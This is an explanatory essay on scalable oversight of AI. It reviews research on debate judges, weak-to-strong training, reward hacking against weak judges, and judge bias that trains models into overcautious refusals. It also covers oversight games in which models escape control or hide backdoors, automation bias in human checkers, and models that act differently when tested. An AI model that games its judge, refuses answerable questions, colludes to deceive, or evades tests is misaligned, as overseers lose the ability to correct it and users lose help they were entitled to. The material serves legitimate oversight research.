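Weak judges may do better when their advisers cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge scored 6.3% higher on average with cooperation, but two stronger judges scored 3.7% and 2.8% lower. The stronger judges could probably learn something from the conflict in a debate. Cooperation is also risky because if both advisers make the same mistake, the judge will hear no objection.

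### Training on a weaker judge's verdicts

A human overseer wants more than a correct verdict on one answer, because the verdicts also shape how the system behaves later. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by training a strong model on answers supplied by a weak one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems much more capable than they are. The study's main measure is the "performance gap recovered":

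(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

When GPT-4 trained on answers to language tasks from a teacher model about as capable as GPT-2, it recovered roughly half the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it would have reached by training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and GPT-4 would have scored 90% after training on correct answers, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 75%. A method that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%.

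A student model can surpass its teacher because it already has much of the needed ability, and the teacher's labels mainly indicate which part of it to use. Burns and colleagues warn that the method did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train real assistants. They also expect future models to be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. A model that learns to reproduce its overseer's errors will give wrong answers that the overseer approves.

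In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic tested whether Claude could find better ways to train a strong model under a weak teacher. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 beat a human team, The Decoder reports. Their method recovered 97% of the gap on small models but produced no statistically significant improvement on one of Anthropic's production models, according to gentic.news. Oversight methods that work in the laboratory may therefore fail on production models, where oversight matters most.

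Training also gives a system many chances to find its judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Correct answers score higher on average, so the system improves at first. But if it finds a style of wrong answer that the judge approves 95% of the time, those answers will score higher than correct ones. Researchers call this reward hacking. A platform does something similar when it satisfies an age-check rule by accepting a library card, but the system needn't intend anything, since training strengthens whatever scores well.

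In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When they added a critic that argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The difference at the peak was small, but with the critic, accuracy then stayed high instead of falling. This matters because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

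The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In preliminary runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, though a short limit can also cut off a good argument. They could see the problem because they had the true answers, whereas a judge overwhelmed by long criticisms might have concluded that most solutions were bad.

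### How a judge's doubts spread

An overseer's systematic doubts can do more damage than scattered mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and half a point for admitting ignorance. Answering therefore had a higher expected score than admitting ignorance only if the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

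In one experiment, the judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 96%. Among 750 training questions, the model correctly named the capitals of 12 former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions about former states' capitals that it could have answered correctly before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

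To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. Refusals rose from 5% to 90%. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem, and a majority vote of five judges did not prevent it, because the judges shared the same doubt. These were small models answering short questions, but a judge with a similar doubt about every mention of self-harm might teach a chatbot to turn away a teenager who asks where to get help, and the developer's usual statistics might not reveal it.

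By contrast, the judge's knowledge of individual answers had little effect on new questions, where a well-informed judge helped the model get only about one more right per hundred. Rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier answers, without any judge, worked about as well as training on the answer key. For tasks like these, an overseer's prejudices about a whole category may matter more than how many facts she knows.

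### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the skill gap itself affects oversight. They had AI models of different abilities play games in which one side tried to escape oversight and the other tried to stop it. They compared the models using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points below its opponent at a game can expect to win about once in 11 games. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the overseer's general ability were 400 points lower than that of the AI it oversees.

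| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for stronger systems. They already allow for intermediate overseers, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so extra steps help only if each is fairly reliable.

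Arranging the task in the overseer's favour helps far more than adding layers of supervision. Suppose general ability translates directly into skill at the game, the overseer is 400 points weaker than the system, and neither role has an advantage. Direct oversight then succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points lowers this to 6%, because each step succeeds only 24% of the time and both must succeed. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point head start, direct oversight succeeds half the time. Two steps, at 76% each, raise that to 58%, and a third step lowers it to 56%.

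Debate did best partly because greater capability helped judges but gave debaters little advantage. Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Pretending to escape in a game also differs from actually escaping. The models tested are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the trend is still a concern. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

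### People who check algorithms

Most laws on the subject rely on a person to do the checking. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But people who check a machine's work tend to accept its suggestions too readily, which psychologists call automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were right 46% of the time and the least experienced only 20%.

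In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make matters worse because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

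A defender of these policies could point out that an imperfect checker still catches some errors. Green's argument doesn't require removing her, but it does require finding out how many errors she catches. If an algorithm is wrong once in 200 cases, an official who approves everything will be right 99.5% of the time, and her record will look excellent. Airports have a similar problem, so they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners are paying attention.

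According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a human overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She also needs the authority and skill to intervene, and a practical way to do so in the time available. A radiologist with a target for scans per hour may have full authority to overrule the software but no time to do it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present isn't enough. When oversight fails, that person may be blamed for a decision she had no real chance to prevent.

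They also warn that relying on AI can erode the skill needed to check it. They cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI assistance was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it after they had become used to it. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. But if reliance on AI explains the drop, the competence gap can grow even when the machine stays the same. An organisation that wants its staff to catch a machine's errors may have to make them do some of the work unaided.

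### Children, companies and AI systems

These experiments resemble the problems of parents and regulators in some ways, but the better-informed party differs in each case.

| | Child | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage over the overseer | Fluency | Facts and expertise | Speed, knowledge and skill, and perhaps eventually judgement |
| How the gap may change | The child's judgement matures | Disclosure and expert staff can narrow it | New models can widen it |
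| Best evidence | What the child says and does | Internal documents, staff and usage data | Repeated tests and records of its actions |
| Overseer's main powers | Conversation, rules and limits | Fines, orders and lawsuits | Retraining, restriction and shutdown |

A father who can't find the privacy menu can still usefully ask his daughter how she knows who her new friend is, because he can judge her answer better than she can. Asking an AI system sensible questions also works, but only while the overseer can evaluate the replies. Once the system's judgement also exceeds the overseer's, she is closer to the weak judges who summarised the critic's claims without checking them.

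Parents also expect to give up their authority when a 13-year-old becomes an adult with her own responsibilities and legal rights. Sensible parents relax the rules as her judgement improves. But a more capable AI system isn't necessarily more likely to do what its overseer wants, so greater ability is a reason to trust it with harder tasks only if there is separate evidence about how it behaves.

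A company is in some respects easier to hold to account than an AI system. Meta's employees wrote its most damaging documents for each other rather than for a judge. An AI system may write out its reasoning before it answers, but training can change what it writes, and the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer. A court can't fine a model, which has no money, but it can fine the developer, so the tools that work on companies are still useful. They are more limited here, because a demand for documents reveals what the developer knows, and the developer may not understand its own system very well.

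Researchers have a great advantage in overseeing AI systems because they can repeat their tests, whereas a parent can't rerun her daughter's first conversation with a stranger. They can give the same model the same request 10,000 times, or change one word and compare the results. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 conversations, researchers would have a 90% chance of missing it in 100 tests, but would almost certainly find it in 10,000. Outsiders still need access to run these tests, and evaluators embedded in AI companies have had to negotiate for it.

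Even 10,000 tests won't help if nobody recognises the dangerous behaviour, or if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. An AI system that can distinguish a test from ordinary use poses the same problem, and repeating the test only repeats the misleading result.

Several lessons from child safety also apply to AI. One is to test the overseer before relying on her, because training, like a fine, works only if the overseer can tell good behaviour from bad. With AI, researchers can test this directly by giving the judge answers already known to be right or wrong. They should check each category separately, because a good average can hide poor judgement in one category, as in the example of former capitals.

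A second, independent source is also worth having for both regulators and AI judges, as long as they can check some of its information. More sources of the same kind may add little. Five AI judges with the same doubt were no better than one, and the same goes for directors who have all read the same management papers.

Proxies are likely to fail faster with AI than with companies. A platform's staff have to think of an easy way around a rule and agree to use it, while training can generate an enormous number of answers and keep the ones the judge likes. An overseer who relies on a proxy therefore needs to keep comparing it with the result she cares about, at least on a sample of cases.

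Limits hold up best when they require little understanding from the overseer. A private account protects a girl even if her mother has never heard of the setting. Similarly, an AI system without permission to send money can't empty a bank account through a mistake its overseer missed. Such limits make the system less useful, and a capable system may get around them, as teenagers do. Someone with technical knowledge still has to choose and test them, but the person supervising the system each day doesn't have to follow its reasoning.
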